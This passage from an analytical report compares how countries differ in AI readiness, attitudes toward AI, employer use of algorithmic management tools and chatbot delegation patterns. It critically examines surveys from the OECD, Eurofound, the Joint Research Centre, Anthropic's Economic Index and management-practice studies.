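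AI could also affect a country's politics. Kiss and Rosa-García cite work by Chu and colleagues (2025), whose evidence is consistent with AI making countries more authoritarian. Recent AI is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern, because the 2017 scores predate it, but a country's politics and its use of technology may have shaped each other over a longer period.

### Readiness is not willingness

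Komatsu and colleagues correlated Hofstede's six dimensions with the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, compiled by the consultancy Oxford Insights, across 61 countries. Readiness rises with individualism (a correlation of 0.55) and long-term orientation (0.47), and falls with power distance (−0.38) and uncertainty avoidance (−0.31). Masculinity and indulgence show no clear link to readiness. In a model with all six dimensions, only individualism and long-term orientation remained statistically significant, and the six together accounted for 55% of the variation in readiness.

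They did not control for income, which is a serious gap because rich countries tend to score high on individualism and can also afford the data centres, universities and technology sector that contribute to readiness. Culture may have little to do with readiness. The three countries that Komatsu and colleagues single out show how loosely the two are connected. Tightness scores from Gelfand's survey are added for comparison.

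| Country | Readiness (rank) | Individualism | Long-term orientation | Power distance | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87.0 (1st) | 91 | 26 | 40 | 5.1 |
| Singapore | 84.3 (2nd) | 20 | 72 | 74 | 10.4 |
| Japan | 75.8 (12th) | 46 | 88 | 54 | 8.6 |

The United States and Singapore hold the top two places with nearly opposite cultures. Komatsu and colleagues conclude that different cultural profiles can support different routes to readiness, such as start-ups in one country and state planning in the other. Denford, Dawson and Desouza reached a similar view in a study of 33 countries, summarized in QUT's *The hidden driver of AI success*. They found that half of Hofstede's dimensions mattered only in combination with others, and that several combinations led to high readiness. This view may be right, but it is hard to test because six dimensions that can each be high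 or low make 64 possible profiles, and a sample of 33 countries leaves at least 31 of them empty.

The readiness index also measures how well prepared a government is to use AI in public services, not how willing managers are to delegate decisions to it. Its 40 indicators cover government itself, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. A country could have excellent data centres and still have a law that forbids managers to let software choose whom to dismiss.

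Individualism relates differently to readiness for AI and to willingness to accept it. In Komatsu and colleagues' data, more individualist countries are readier for AI. In Kiss and Rosa-García's data, which use a different individualism score, they are less accepting of it, at least until the researchers control for education, income and AI literacy. Using readiness as a proxy for willingness would therefore give the wrong sign. The mismatch is milder in Japan, which ranks twelfth for readiness. Komatsu and colleagues cite the Melbourne survey's finding that 70% of Japanese respondents are concerned about negative outcomes from AI, and Japanese managers report fewer algorithmic management tools than American or European managers do. The tightness result, however, suggests that Japanese managers would rely on AI more than Americans do. They may well follow good advice in a scenario while their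 firms buy less of the software.

*Why Do Enterprises Adopt AI?* (Radu, 2026) examines how far government readiness and Hofstede's cultural dimensions shape AI adoption by European enterprises.

### Trust in institutions

People might accept a machine's decision because they trust the institutions that oversee it. An employee may feel safe with scheduling software if a regulator inspects it and a court will hear complaints. But people might also turn to machines because they distrust the humans who would otherwise decide. An employee who thinks promotions go to the boss's relatives may well prefer that a program decide. People in countries with high institutional trust should be more willing to delegate decisions to machines if the first motive dominates, and less willing if the second does.

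Comparisons between countries mostly suggest that trust in government goes with a favourable attitude to AI. Kiss and Rosa-García describe a study by Pham and colleagues (2025) of 4,004 people in eight European countries, grouped into full and flawed democracies by the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy score. People in the flawed democracies reported more trust in government bodies and a more positive attitude to AI. Southeast Asia's combination of optimism about AI and trust in government regulation fits this pattern, as does the added effect of government endorsement on managers in tight cultures.

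None of this is strong evidence. Pham and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of democracy in a more specific measure, trust in AI solutions. The link could also come entirely from differences in how people answer surveys.

Trust in institutions might also explain, in a way that neither prediction covers, why Danes welcome AI at work while hardly any of them approve of automatic dismissal. People who rely on unions, courts and regulators to protect them may welcome the technology because they expect those institutions to forbid such uses.

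The surveys give less support to the idea that distrust of officials makes machines look fairer. If this were a common motive, AI judges should be fairly popular wherever people think the courts are corrupt or biased. Yet people feared AI judges in all 20 countries that Dong and colleagues surveyed, surely including some where confidence in the courts is low. The researchers did not ask whether people would rather face a human judge, though, and a defendant could fear an AI judge but still prefer it to a human judge who takes bribes. To test the idea, a survey would have to offer people a choice between an AI system and the officials or managers they actually deal with.

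### Inferring motives from averages

Nearly all of these studies compare countries, but readers tend to take the results as descriptions of people. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy, and the two motives behind institutional trust illustrate it. Suppose two countries have 100 people each, and every person either trusts officials or doesn't, and either accepts or rejects letting software decide.

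| | People who trust officials | Of these, accept software | People who distrust officials | Of these, accept software | Total who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 16 (80%) | 64% |
| Country B | 30 | 6 (20%) | 70 | 28 (40%) | 34% |

Within each country, people who distrust officials are 20 percentage points more likely to accept the software than people who trust them. But country A has more trust and more acceptance than the other country, so a researcher with only the two averages would conclude that trust in officials makes people accept software. When all 200 people are pooled, about 49% of those who trust officials accept the software, as do about 49% of those who don't, so trust appears to make no difference. Some other difference between the countries in this example, perhaps the law or the quality of the software, raises acceptance among everyone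 in country A.

Real data can contain the same sort of reversal between countries and individuals. In the 47-country comparison, more democratic countries are warier of AI. Researchers in Vienna and Munich analysed surveys of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries and found that in most of them the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that, according to their analysis, holding this view more strongly makes people less satisfied with democracy. The two findings are not directly comparable, because seeing AI as a threat to jobs is only one form of wariness, and satisfaction with democracy is not the same as a country's democracy score.

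The same caution applies to culture scores. Gelfand's national averages are very reliable, at 0.97 on the formula above, because each comes from about 200 people. But the scale is much less reliable for individuals, and only 13% of the variation in their answers is between countries. The rest is between people in the same country. *Reaction to norm transgressions and Islamization threat* reports that the six items had an internal consistency of 0.45 among Russian participants and 0.49 among German ones, which means that a person who agreed with one statement about strict norms often disagreed with another. Researchers usually want at least 0.7.

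Japan's score is 3.5 points above that of the United States, or about one and a quarter times the typical spread between countries. If individual answers are normally distributed, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would describe a stricter country than a randomly chosen American roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% if nationality made no difference. A retailer would learn more about whether its managers in Osaka and Ohio would overrule the shift software by asking them than by considering their nationalities.

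## Surveys of employers and records of AI use

Researchers have asked managers in several countries what software their firms use to manage staff, but rarely whether they would overrule it. One of the widest comparisons comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In 2024, interviewers questioned more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The managers' answers describe how their firms use the software, not their own attitudes toward it.

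### Fifteen tools in six countries

The researchers listed 15 tools and counted a firm as using algorithmic management if its manager reported at least one of them.

| Type of tool | Tools on the list | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Allocating schedules, allocating activities, assigning clients, giving task instructions | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
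| Monitoring | Completion of work, working time, speed, content or tone of conversations and emails, location, fatigue, health and safety | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation | Setting targets, rewarding good work, sanctioning poor work, keeping a leaderboard | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| At least one tool | | 90% | 79% | 40% |

The share of firms is similar across the four European countries, from 76% in Italy to 81% in France. The shares for evaluation vary more, from 27% in Italy to 40% in France. The United States also leads in the number of tools. More than three quarters of American managers report ten or more of the 15, while European firms typically have three to five, and most Japanese firms with any such software have only one type.

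Among American firms, 90% have at least one tool and about 90% have each type, so nearly every firm that has any of this software has all three types. Very few managers report fewer than eight tools. This is odd, because new technology usually spreads piecemeal, which would normally leave many firms with only two or three tools. Vendors may sell scheduling, monitoring and scoring as one package, which would produce this pattern, but some managers may have just said yes to every item. Such answering habits probably don't explain the whole gap between America and Europe, but the count of ten or more tools deserves less confidence than the 90%.

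The definition is also wide enough to include software that collects data about workers without processing them, such as an electronic time clock, and the OECD attributes its high totals to this breadth. In Europe, the simpler tools are the most common. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, reports that firms most often monitor working time (44%) and the completion of tasks (40%). Only 15% monitor the speed of work, 12% location and 5% fatigue.

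The countries differ most in monitoring what staff say and write. According to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary by the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, 55% of American firms do this, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan. Dividing these figures by the share of firms with any tool gives about 61% of American users, 8% of European users and 20% of Japanese users. Japanese firms are about half as likely as European ones to have any tool, but those that do are more than twice as likely to monitor what staff say and write. The OECD lists regulation, attitudes and talks with worker representatives as possible reasons why firms avoid such tools, but does not separate their effects.

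In every country, managers whose firms had none of the tools most often cited cost as the reason. In the European countries and Japan, staff resistance came second, cited by 56% to 67% of these managers depending on the country, and concern for workers came third. After cost, American managers instead cited a lack of skills (68%), then poor data and weak IT systems (33% each), and they were more likely to expect their firms to adopt the tools later. Judging by these answers, American firms without the software mostly can't use it yet, while many European and Japanese firms expect trouble from staff if they try. But the answers about staff resistance are managers' guesses about their employees, and Dong and colleagues found that people in all 20 countries they surveyed tended to overestimate how much their compatriots fear AI at work.

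None of the 15 tools covers hiring, and dismissal could be covered only under sanctions for poor work. The omission of hiring is a big gap, because American firms seem to use AI most there. *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI* (Davis, 2024) cites a survey in which 60% of American recruitment and hiring managers reported AI tools such as CV screeners. In another American survey, 26% of personnel staff said they used some form of AI, mainly for recruitment. Only a tenth of those, or about 3% of all respondents, had AI that monitors employees. The share of firms with monitoring tools in the OECD survey is far higher, presumably because most of the monitoring software that managers in that survey had in mind contains no AI.

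### How far the tools decide

The published OECD results do not separate software that informs decisions from software that makes them. A retailer whose software posts the rota on its own would appear in the figures as a firm that automates scheduling, and so would a retailer whose manager rewrites the software's draft.

The managers' opinions contain some clues. Of those whose firms use the tools, 60% said that they improved the quality of their own decisions, because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. Someone who had handed decisions over to a program would hardly report more autonomy in making them, which suggests that most saw the software as support. (Some may have meant autonomy from their own bosses.)

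Yet nearly two thirds of the managers had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Managers would have little reason to worry about this unless the software had at least shaped the decision. Another 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and the same share thought it did not adequately protect workers' health. American managers, who have the most tools, reported the most concerns, though they also commonly thought the software made decisions less biased. European and Japanese managers were more likely to think it had no effect on bias or increased it.

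The tools with the most direct consequences for workers are among the less common. Across the six countries, 23% of firms have software that rewards good work and 14% have software that sanctions poor work. Sanctioning software is the less common type in every country.

De Micheli and colleagues divide algorithmic management into assisted, augmented and automated, which correspond roughly to informing, recommending, and deciding with little or no human involvement. Based on earlier research, they judge that many current systems only assist or augment, or handle only cases whose parameters people have set in advance. They add that ordinary software can end up functioning as a management tool without anyone planning it. For example, a messaging app such as WhatsApp, which firms would not classify as a manager, can put employees under strong pressure.

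A newer Flash Eurobarometer, a quick poll for the European Commission, covered small and medium-sized EU companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps". The Commission published the results on 14 October 2026. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% already use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. The definition includes both tools that decide automatically and tools that make recommendations to people, who then decide. Most users described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

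Many of these companies do not use the technology on their staff. The most common application among users is customer service (47%), followed by monitoring performance and productivity (36%) and logistics, planning and scheduling (30%). Since 42% of the companies polled use the technology, about 15% of all those polled use it for monitoring and about 13% for logistics, planning and scheduling. Both shares are far below the European figures from the OECD survey, which used a broader list of tools and left out very small firms.

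In the same poll, 90% of companies said that people make the decisions, and EUbusiness adds that only 2% of decisions are fully automated. It is unclear what the 2% is a share of. Companies can't easily count their decisions in a short interview, so it is more likely the share of companies that chose the answer "fully automated". If only companies that use AI answered, fewer than 1% of all the companies polled would be letting software decide alone.

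Either way, the 2% is probably too low, because companies can misjudge how much their software decides, as the British data protection regulator found with recruitment tools. A company where a manager clicks "approve" on every rota the software produces would sincerely answer that people decide. The 90% reflects how companies see themselves, and perhaps how they would like the Commission to see them, since it is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that will deal with algorithmic management.

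Companies' answers about trust are more informative, because companies have less reason to flatter themselves on that subject. Almost half (49%) do not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff, although 61% say that AI helps them make decisions and 75% expect it to improve job quality. European companies therefore resemble the Finnish public of 2024, which liked AI at work but doubted its decisions. Companies cite investment costs (50%), legal uncertainty (49%) and lack of expertise (48%) about equally often as barriers to wider use.

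### What European workers report

Surveys of workers can show how many people the software affects, which surveys of managers can't. De Micheli and colleagues compare four surveys from 2024. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, surveyed workers, and so did the Eurobarometer, whose questions about dismissal produced the 2% in Denmark. The EU's safety agency, EU-OSHA, and the OECD surveyed companies.

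Estimates of algorithmic management vary widely between surveys. Eurofound found that it influences the work of about 42% of EU workers, and the Eurobarometer put the figure at 51%, while EU-OSHA found that 14.5% of companies use it. The estimates differ most for Italy, where EU-OSHA reported use by 7.7% of companies and the OECD reported 76% in the same year. EU-OSHA asked whether firms used "machines, systems or computers" to monitor performance, whereas the OECD asked about software that partly or fully automates a task and listed many more tasks to which firms could answer yes.

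The surveys also rank the countries differently, which is a bigger problem than the different levels they report. De Micheli and colleagues say that the rankings are not correlated, and correlations calculated from their figures for the 27 member states largely support this. Eurofound's figures correlate with the Eurobarometer's at only 0.16 and with EU-OSHA's at 0.02. The Eurobarometer's and EU-OSHA's figures correlate at 0.50, but Finland comes first and Greece last in both. Without those two countries, the correlation falls to 0.26.

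In a fifth survey, the countries fall in yet another order. For the AIM-WORK survey of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, interviewers called randomly chosen mobile numbers in late 2024 and early 2025 and spoke to 70,316 people across the EU. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias et al., 2025) estimates how far each country differs from Germany after adjusting for workers' industry, occupation, education, age, sex, firm size and use of digital tools. The last column of the table ranks the countries by these estimates.

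| Country | Workers, Eurofound | Workers, Eurobarometer | Companies, EU-OSHA | Place among 27, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 70.1% | 47.0% | 17.6% | 17th to 19th |
| Netherlands | 65.9% | 41.3% | 10.7% | 26th |
| Finland | 41.7% | 69.1% | 31.2% | 17th to 19th |
| Germany | 38.1% | 47.5% | 16.5% | 17th to 19th |
| Spain | 41.9% | 51.8% | 12.0% | 2nd |
| Poland | 39.4% | 52.2% | 10.8% | 1st |
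| Greece | 27.2% | 36.1% | 6.0% | 27th |

The Netherlands ranks second in the EU in Eurofound's survey and second to last in the Joint Research Centre's. Poland is below average in Eurofound's survey and first in the Joint Research Centre's. Only Greece ranks about the same in every list, at or very near the bottom.

This is partly because the interviewers asked about different experiences. Eurofound's questions include whether "a computer programme" monitors the worker's performance. The Joint Research Centre counted only software that directs or evaluates people, and treated monitoring alone separately. Danish and Dutch employees do much of their work on computers that routinely record it, but perhaps few of them take instructions from the software. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues find that the northern countries have the most workers who use AI chatbots, but that the combination of digital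 monitoring and algorithmic direction is much more common in Central and Eastern Europe. In Poland, more than 20% of workers are both physically tracked and directed by software, compared with about 7% in the EU as a whole.

Workers who use only a mobile device on the job report clearly more algorithmic management than those who use a computer, and this difference is larger than the one between Poland and Germany. Software that sends a driver to the next address manages the worker more than a clerk's desktop software does. A country's average therefore also depends on its mix of industries. In Eurofound's survey, exposure ranges from 24% of workers in agriculture to 69% in finance, a slightly wider gap than the one between Portugal (27%) and Denmark (70%).

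Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues think labour market institutions may also play a large part, since many workers in Spain and Poland are on temporary and insecure contracts. Their model accounts for only about 13% of the variation between individuals. They also describe its outcome as a yes-or-no answer in one place and a count of practices in another, so the order of the countries is easier to use than the size of the gaps between them.

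The AIM-WORK survey has the best question for measuring delegation in practice, because it refers to automatic allocation. Among employees, 24% say that software allocates their working time automatically and 21% say the same of their tasks. Software ranks 12% of employees against colleagues and sets the speed of work for 5%. But a cashier who receives her shifts on her phone cannot tell whether a manager checked the rota before it went out. And 20% of self-employed people, who in principle manage themselves, also report that software allocates their working time. Some may depend on a client's app, as Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suspect, and others may simply use their own calendar software. If self-employed people counted their own calendars, some employees probably did too.

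CEC European Managers, a confederation of managers' unions, gives much higher figures from a newer Eurofound survey, in which three quarters of respondents have their time tracked constantly and about two thirds have their communications and screens monitored. It describes workers who log in to digital platforms to receive assignments, so the respondents were probably mostly platform workers. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues report that 37% of all EU workers have employers who monitor their hours digitally.

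### What people hand to a chatbot

Surveys depend on what people notice and admit. Usage records avoid this problem because they show what people asked an AI system to do. Anthropic publishes such records for its chatbot Claude in its Economic Index, and the third report, from 2025, was the first to compare countries.

Anthropic runs anonymized conversations through a classifier that matches each one to a task from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and labels how the person and Claude worked together. In automation, Claude produces the work with minimal input. The user may give a single instruction and take the result, which Anthropic calls directive use, or may report what happened when they tried it, for example by pasting an error message. In augmentation, the person and Claude collaborate. The user asks for an explanation, goes back and forth on a draft, or asks for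 comments on work they have already done.

By the third report, automation had overtaken augmentation, 49.1% of conversations to 47%. Directive use alone had grown from 27% to 39% in about nine months. Anthropic thinks users may be gaining confidence as the models improve.

To compare countries, the company divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea have the highest ratios. Use rises by about 0.7% for every 1% of extra GDP per head. People in countries with low use are more likely to hand whole tasks to Claude than people in countries with high use, who are more likely to collaborate with it.

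This pattern could have come from differences in what people use Claude for. Lower-use countries tend to use Claude more for programming, and programmers may hand over more of their work than teachers do. If people everywhere automated 60% of programming conversations and 40% of the rest, a country where half the conversations were about programming would have an automation share of 50%, and one where 30% were would have 46%, even though users in both countries behaved identically. Anthropic therefore controlled for the mix of tasks and found that people in low-use countries were still more likely than those in high-use countries to ask for finished work.

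The direction of this finding is more trustworthy than its size. According to Anthropic, a 1% increase in use per person goes with roughly 3% less automation. If that held generally, a country with twice another's use would have about an eighth as much automation as the other, which is not plausible when automation makes up half of all conversations. Anthropic probably meant a much larger increase in use, perhaps a whole point on its index.

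Anthropic does not know the cause but suggests that early adopters may be more comfortable letting Claude do the work, or that other cultural and economic factors are responsible. The cultural explanation has some support, because low-use countries are mostly poorer, and the Melbourne survey found more trust in AI in emerging economies than in advanced ones. But the cause may not be cultural. The daily limit on free accounts gives people a reason to ask for the finished article in one message. And where few people use Claude, those who do are an unusual group, perhaps freelancers who sell finished work.

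Automation has also grown as use has grown, and in Anthropic's research on its coding agent, experienced users approved more actions automatically. Both trends are the opposite of what we would expect if more use made people collaborate more. The difference between countries therefore probably reflects who the users are, and it would be unsafe to predict that Nigerians will automate less as more of them take up Claude.

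The records have a more basic weakness for studying company decisions, because automation measures who does the work rather than who decides, and a transcript ends before the user acts on it. If the retailer's manager in Ohio asks Claude for a complete rota, dislikes it and rewrites half, the classifier would label the conversation directive automation, although she kept all the authority. If her colleague in Osaka describes an employee he intends to dismiss, asks whether his reasoning is sound, and changes his mind because of the answer, the classifier would label the conversation augmentation, although Claude would have had far more influence over somebody's job.

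Few of the conversations come from managers. Management tasks made up 3% of the total in the 2025 report, down from 5%, while computer and mathematical tasks made up well over a third. Many users were presumably students, hobbyists or employees doing their own work, and all of them had chosen Claude over its competitors.

Records of business customers who connect their own programs to Claude are more relevant to organizational decisions. Anthropic classifies 77% of these customers' interactions as automation and 12% as augmentation. The large difference from the chatbot's users arises partly because, when a firm's program sends Claude a request, there is usually nobody there to discuss the answer. A person may still check the result later in a system the records don't cover. Computing or mathematics accounts for 44% of this traffic, so most of what these firms have automated is likely to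 be code and paperwork.

### Why the rankings disagree

Headlines often merge measures of having an automated tool with measures of making decisions with one. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) also reports, under its photograph, the OECD's finding that eight in ten European companies use an automated tool to manage their employees. Both figures can be true, since a company can have such a tool without using it to make decisions.

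Employer and worker surveys disagree partly because they count different things. If a company with 200 employees uses scheduling software for the 50 who work in its warehouse, an employer survey counts the whole company as a user, while a survey of its workers finds that software schedules 25% of them. American figures show a gap of this kind. According to the OECD, about 90% of firms have software that instructs workers, but when Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) surveyed workers, nearly 40% reported that algorithms assigned their tasks or schedules. Davis, who cites the 40% figure, notes that these tools may or may not involve AI. Workers may also fail to notice the software. Many managers in the OECD survey thought that their staff knew about it, but De Micheli and colleagues point out that surveys of workers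 suggest a substantial number do not.

The rest of the disagreement is substantive, as Japan shows. Japanese firms use algorithmic management far less than firms in the other five countries. Yet Japan accounts for about as much Claude use as India or Brazil, with far fewer people, so individual Japanese workers are hardly reluctant to use AI. Employees can use a chatbot every day in a country where managers write the rota by hand. Poland shows the opposite pattern. Its workers use relatively little AI by the standards of its Northern European neighbours, but its firms use a great deal of algorithmic management.

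Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues report that AI chatbot use is especially common among workers in Denmark, Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland and Austria. None of the five is in the top half of the list that Poland leads. In Europe, at least, how quickly a country takes up AI seems to be separate from how quickly it lets software manage people.

The strongest evidence is on which firms have the tools. American firms have more of them than European firms, which have more than Japanese firms. Differences in law probably explain part of this ranking, and differences in management may too. It is unknown whether the ranking is the same for how much firms let the software decide, because the OECD results don't settle the question and the 2% from the 2026 poll is an EU average. The number of tools doesn't measure delegation, since an American firm with twelve tools and a manager who checks everything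 has delegated less than a Spanish firm with one tool that nobody checks.

Companies hold better evidence in their scheduling and personnel systems, which can record how often a manager changes the proposed rota and how long a file stays open before someone approves a dismissal. Comparing these records across countries would show who holds authority far more directly than interviews could, but companies have little reason to share them. De Micheli and colleagues found firms reluctant to share their experience of algorithmic management, particularly in logistics, where firms worried about confidentiality and about what researchers might find.

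## Research on how firms in different countries are managed

Economists began comparing how firms are run in different countries in the early 2000s, long before managers could use chatbots, so AI can't have caused the differences they found. If those differences correlate with today's use of software, they might help predict where companies will let AI make decisions. The research covers how systematically a firm monitors and rewards its staff and how far up the hierarchy a decision has to go, two features that are easy to confuse.

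### Scoring firms by telephone

The World Management Survey measures how systematic a firm's management is. It covers over 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals in more than 35 countries, according to *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021). An interviewer talks by telephone with someone like a factory or shop manager for at least 45 minutes and scores the firm from 1 to 5 on about 18 topics. These include how the firm monitors work, what targets it sets, whether it identifies good performers, and what it does about poor ones.

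Interviewers ask managers open questions, and *International Data on Measuring Management Practices* gives an example: "Can you tell me how you monitor your production process?" They then ask follow-up questions until they can judge what the firm does. Managers don't know that the interviewers are scoring them, and interviewers don't know how well the firm performs. Open questions avoid much of the trouble with opinion polls, because they don't present statements that some managers would agree with whatever they said.

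American manufacturers have the highest average management score, followed by those in other rich countries such as Japan, Sweden and Canada. Spain and Greece score about the same as Chile and Mexico. India and China score lower, and African countries score lowest. Firms within each country vary widely, and the American average is highest partly because the United States has so few badly run firms.

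Critics suspect that the scale rewards an Anglo-Saxon style of management. Scur and colleagues reply that the link between high scores and good performance is equally strong in every country, and that the practices are too basic to depend much on culture. They also cite an experiment in which Indian textile firms that received free consulting raised their productivity by about 10% for each standard deviation of improvement in management. This is good evidence that the practices work, but the score does not measure who makes decisions. A factory could earn a 5 for monitoring regardless of whether its own manager or a distant head office acted on the results.

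The overall score is a poor predictor of management software use, as Japan shows. Japanese manufacturers rank near the top, yet Japanese firms were by far the least likely in the OECD survey to have any of the 15 tools. The two surveys cover different kinds of firms, but a score that predicted delegation well should not be this far off.

### Trust and the plant manager

For *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen's team interviewed plant managers at almost 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers in 12 countries in the summer of 2006. The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without approval from head office, and who decided on hiring shop-floor staff, launching products, and sales and marketing.

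The interviewers scored real authority rather than formal authority. A manager who needed a sign-off that head office had never refused scored 4 out of 5, while one whose head office agreed about 80% of the time scored 3. Plant managers had the most authority in Sweden, Britain and the United States, and the least in Greece, China, India and Japan. Country and industry together explained about 19% of the variation in plant managers' authority between firms.

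Bloom and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a chief executive who is short of time. Plant managers learn to solve common problems and pass the rare ones up. Each problem passed up takes the executive's time, but a plant manager may handle a problem badly, for example by taking a bribe from an equipment seller. Suppose a plant has 100 problems a month, the manager keeps 80, and the executive solves the other 20 correctly. If the manager handles 90% of the 80 properly, 92 problems end well, compared with 68 if the manager handles only 60% properly. An executive who expects the lower rate will keep more decisions, which also limits the size of the firm. With time for 40 problems a month, the executive can run four plants that each send up 10, but only two that each send up 20.

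The researchers measured trust with the World Values Survey, which asks people whether most people can be trusted. They matched each plant to the share who said yes in its head office's region, or in the parent company's country if the parent was foreign. Firms in more trusting places left more decisions to plant managers. Where trust was 12 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, decentralization was 0.15 standard deviations higher. The figure fell to 0.07 when they compared regions within countries and controlled for industry, firm size and workers' education.

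Bloom and colleagues call this association large, which seems an overstatement. They estimate that moving from the least trusting region, Assam in India (13%), to the most trusting, Norrland in Sweden (76%), would raise decentralization by 0.37 standard deviations. If firms' scores are normally distributed, that would take an average firm from the 50th to about the 64th percentile. Errors in the scores probably hide part of the effect, because when the team interviewed a second manager at 72 of the firms, the scores from the two interviews correlated at only 0.51.

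Most of the evidence that trust itself leads firms to decentralize, and doesn't just accompany good courts or high incomes, comes from multinationals. In California, a Swedish company's subsidiary would typically have more freedom than a French company's, although both work under the same laws and hire from the same labour market. The result also holds when trust is measured by how much people in one country trust people from another. The estimated effect of trust is largest when the chief executive and the plant manager work at different sites. When they share a site, it is less than a third as large and could be due to chance.

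### Passing authority down, or taking it back

Firms that are used to passing authority down may find it natural to pass some to software. Swedish executives already let others make decisions, and the arrangement would work the same way if a program, rather than a plant manager, solved the common problems. On this view, American and Swedish companies would delegate the most to AI.

But the study measured trust in people. Software doesn't take bribes, so an owner in Athens who keeps decisions because the managers might cheat has more to gain from it than an executive in Stockholm. The evidence from Greece doesn't support this idea so far. Greek firms are among the most centralized in the trust study, yet Greek workers are at or near the bottom of every European ranking of exposure to management software. Small firms and tight budgets may explain that.

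Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, predict that AI will let head offices take authority back. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that decisions belong with the person on the spot, because nobody can send all of that person's knowledge to the centre. AI weakens the argument in two ways, by turning local know-how into data that a firm can copy and by letting a head office process far more of it. In their model, central control is certain to be more efficient when

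*m* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of local units, *K* is how many of them head office can process at once, *m* is how many times more a local manager's effort is worth when head office coordinates the units, and *a* is the share of the effort's value that the manager could achieve alone. For a chain of ten similar shops with *a* at 0.2, a head office that can keep track of five needs *m* to be above about 2.5. If software lets it keep track of all ten, 1.24 is enough.

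Their clearest example predates modern AI. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a program from headquarters that told each shop when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Both the software and head office had gained authority, so the two predictions can both come true in one firm. Finding out where the authority went requires asking whether the shop manager can change the plan.

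Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local because the situation is rare and there is little data on it, the law requires a human, or people prefer one. Their evidence mostly concerns rising concentration in American industries, and they leave it to future research to test whether firms that adopt AI centralize their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) also predicts self-reinforcing centralization as a firm gathers data, with less autonomy for most staff, but this too is a theoretical proposition.

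Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2010), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, studied firms in the United States and seven European countries. Planning software that gave plant managers better information was associated with more autonomy for them, because they could find answers without asking. Data networks were associated with less autonomy, because managers could ask head office more easily. AI can be used in either way. An assistant that explains cash flow to a shop manager resembles the planning software, while a system that collects every shop's sales and sends back a rota resembles the network.

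Firms that rely on local judgement also have a reason to keep software in an advisory role. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites research showing that a boss may refuse to delegate to an AI even when it is more accurate, because staff put less work into their judgement when the machine decides. A firm that motivates its shop managers by giving them freedom would lose that benefit if it handed their decisions to a program.

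Five of the six countries in the OECD survey also appear in the trust study. US firms are decentralized and the most likely to have management software, while Japanese firms are centralized and the least likely. But French firms are slightly more likely than German ones to have such software, even though German plant managers have more authority. Five countries would be too few to establish a link between decentralization and management software even if all of them fit the pattern.

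### Why Americans use AI more than Europeans

The best recent evidence linking management to AI concerns whether people use AI at all. For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers online in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, with about 5,000 people per country in mid-2025 and 3,000 in early 2026. In the second round, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of Europeans. The European figures ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. Official business surveys show a similar gap among firms. In early 2025, 7% of American firms and 4% of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services.

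The researchers estimated that the average gap across both rounds would shrink by 55%, or 6.1 of 10.9 percentage points, if Europe had America's mix of education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size. Differences in that mix accounted for all of Sweden's gap and none of Britain's.

Management practices may explain some of the rest. Across eight European countries, the share of firms using AI correlates at 0.81 with average scores from the World Management Survey. However, those scores describe factories in 2013 and 2014, and the comparison leaves out Japan, which is a difficult case. Evidence from individual workers is stronger. In the second round, respondents said how far their employer tied rewards to individual performance, promoted on performance rather than length of service, and acted when someone consistently did poor work. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation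 higher on these questions were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI, and American employers scored highest on average.

These practices seem to matter because firms that have them also encourage their staff to use AI. Among workers whose employers provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if not. Where employers provided tools without encouragement, 21% used AI. Neither training nor the firm's management score made a difference once the researchers allowed for encouragement and tools. Encouragement alone accounts for about 80% of the gap in AI use between the United States and the six European countries.

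Bick and colleagues do not claim to have shown that encouragement causes AI use. Employers presumably encourage AI most in jobs where it is useful, and people who use it every day may be more likely to remember being encouraged. Even so, encouragement from American employers looks like a better explanation of the gap than American temperament.

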